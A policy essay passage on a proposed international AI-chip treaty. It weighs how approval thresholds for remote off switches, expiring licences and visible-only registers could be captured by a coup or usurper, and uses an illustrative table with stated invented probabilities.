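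In answer to the charge that their treaty could help authoritarian rulers, Scher and colleagues argue that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people could end up in control of a superintelligent system, with little to stop them from making their power permanent. They also suggest narrow powers, openness and control by several countries as safeguards. This argument should matter to readers who think such a system is near, but it shows only that having no agreement might be worse, not that the register would be safe.

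Baker and colleagues reply more directly that several parties should have to approve any use of an enforcement tool. How well this works depends on who the parties are. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are five approvers, two in the government and three outside it, such as a foreign state, a foreign court and an international body. A coup captures both government seats. Each outside approver has an independent 10% chance of siding with the usurper and otherwise votes against them.

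| Approvals needed | Chance that the usurper can disable rivals' chips | Chance that the others can disable the usurper's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 100% | 97% |
| Three | 27% | 73% |
| Four | 3% | 0% |
| Five | 0.1% | 0% |

If four of the five approvers must agree to use the switch, the usurper can hardly ever misuse it, but can use their two seats to block its use against their own chips. If only three must agree, the others can probably act against the usurper, but the usurper has about a one-in-four chance of being able to act against them. No number both reliably prevents misuse and reliably lets the others act against the usurper. If all five approvers were government ministries, the number would not matter, because one coup would capture them all.

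The draft treaty is at the cautious end of this scale. Its governing council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could take active decisions only by consensus. Each could also veto decisions by the treaty's technical body. A usurper in either capital could not turn the system against the other country unless that country consented. But the council has to approve challenge inspections, so on the draft's wording the same usurper could presumably block an inspection at home. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten or loosen some limits alone for up to thirty days.

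Chips that need an expiring operating licence stop unless somebody renews it. If four of five approvers had to sign each renewal, a faction that had captured two seats could shut down every chip in the country within one licence period by refusing to sign. Even without a plot, every chip would stop, including those in hospitals' servers, if two rival cabinets could not agree on who should sign. An authority that uses such licences needs a rule for disputed successions, such as automatically renewing existing licences for a year, though that rule would also keep the losing side's chips running.

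Baker and colleagues describe another arrangement, in which the verifier can see licences but cannot refuse them. The state under inspection approves its own requests, using a small number of chips that the verifier knows about and monitors. Because the verifier learns of every licence, a hidden cluster would either be exposed or stop working, but a foreign power could not shut down chips by withholding licences. Inside the country, the chips that grant licences would become worth capturing or sabotaging. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping spares in very secure places, and after a split each side would want to know who was guarding them.

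For most purposes, a register without a remote off switch would be safer. It would help a lawful government count what is missing after a transfer of power, and a usurper who seized it would gain information but no control over anyone's machines. However, the authority could not disable a diverted chip remotely and would have to send somebody to collect it.
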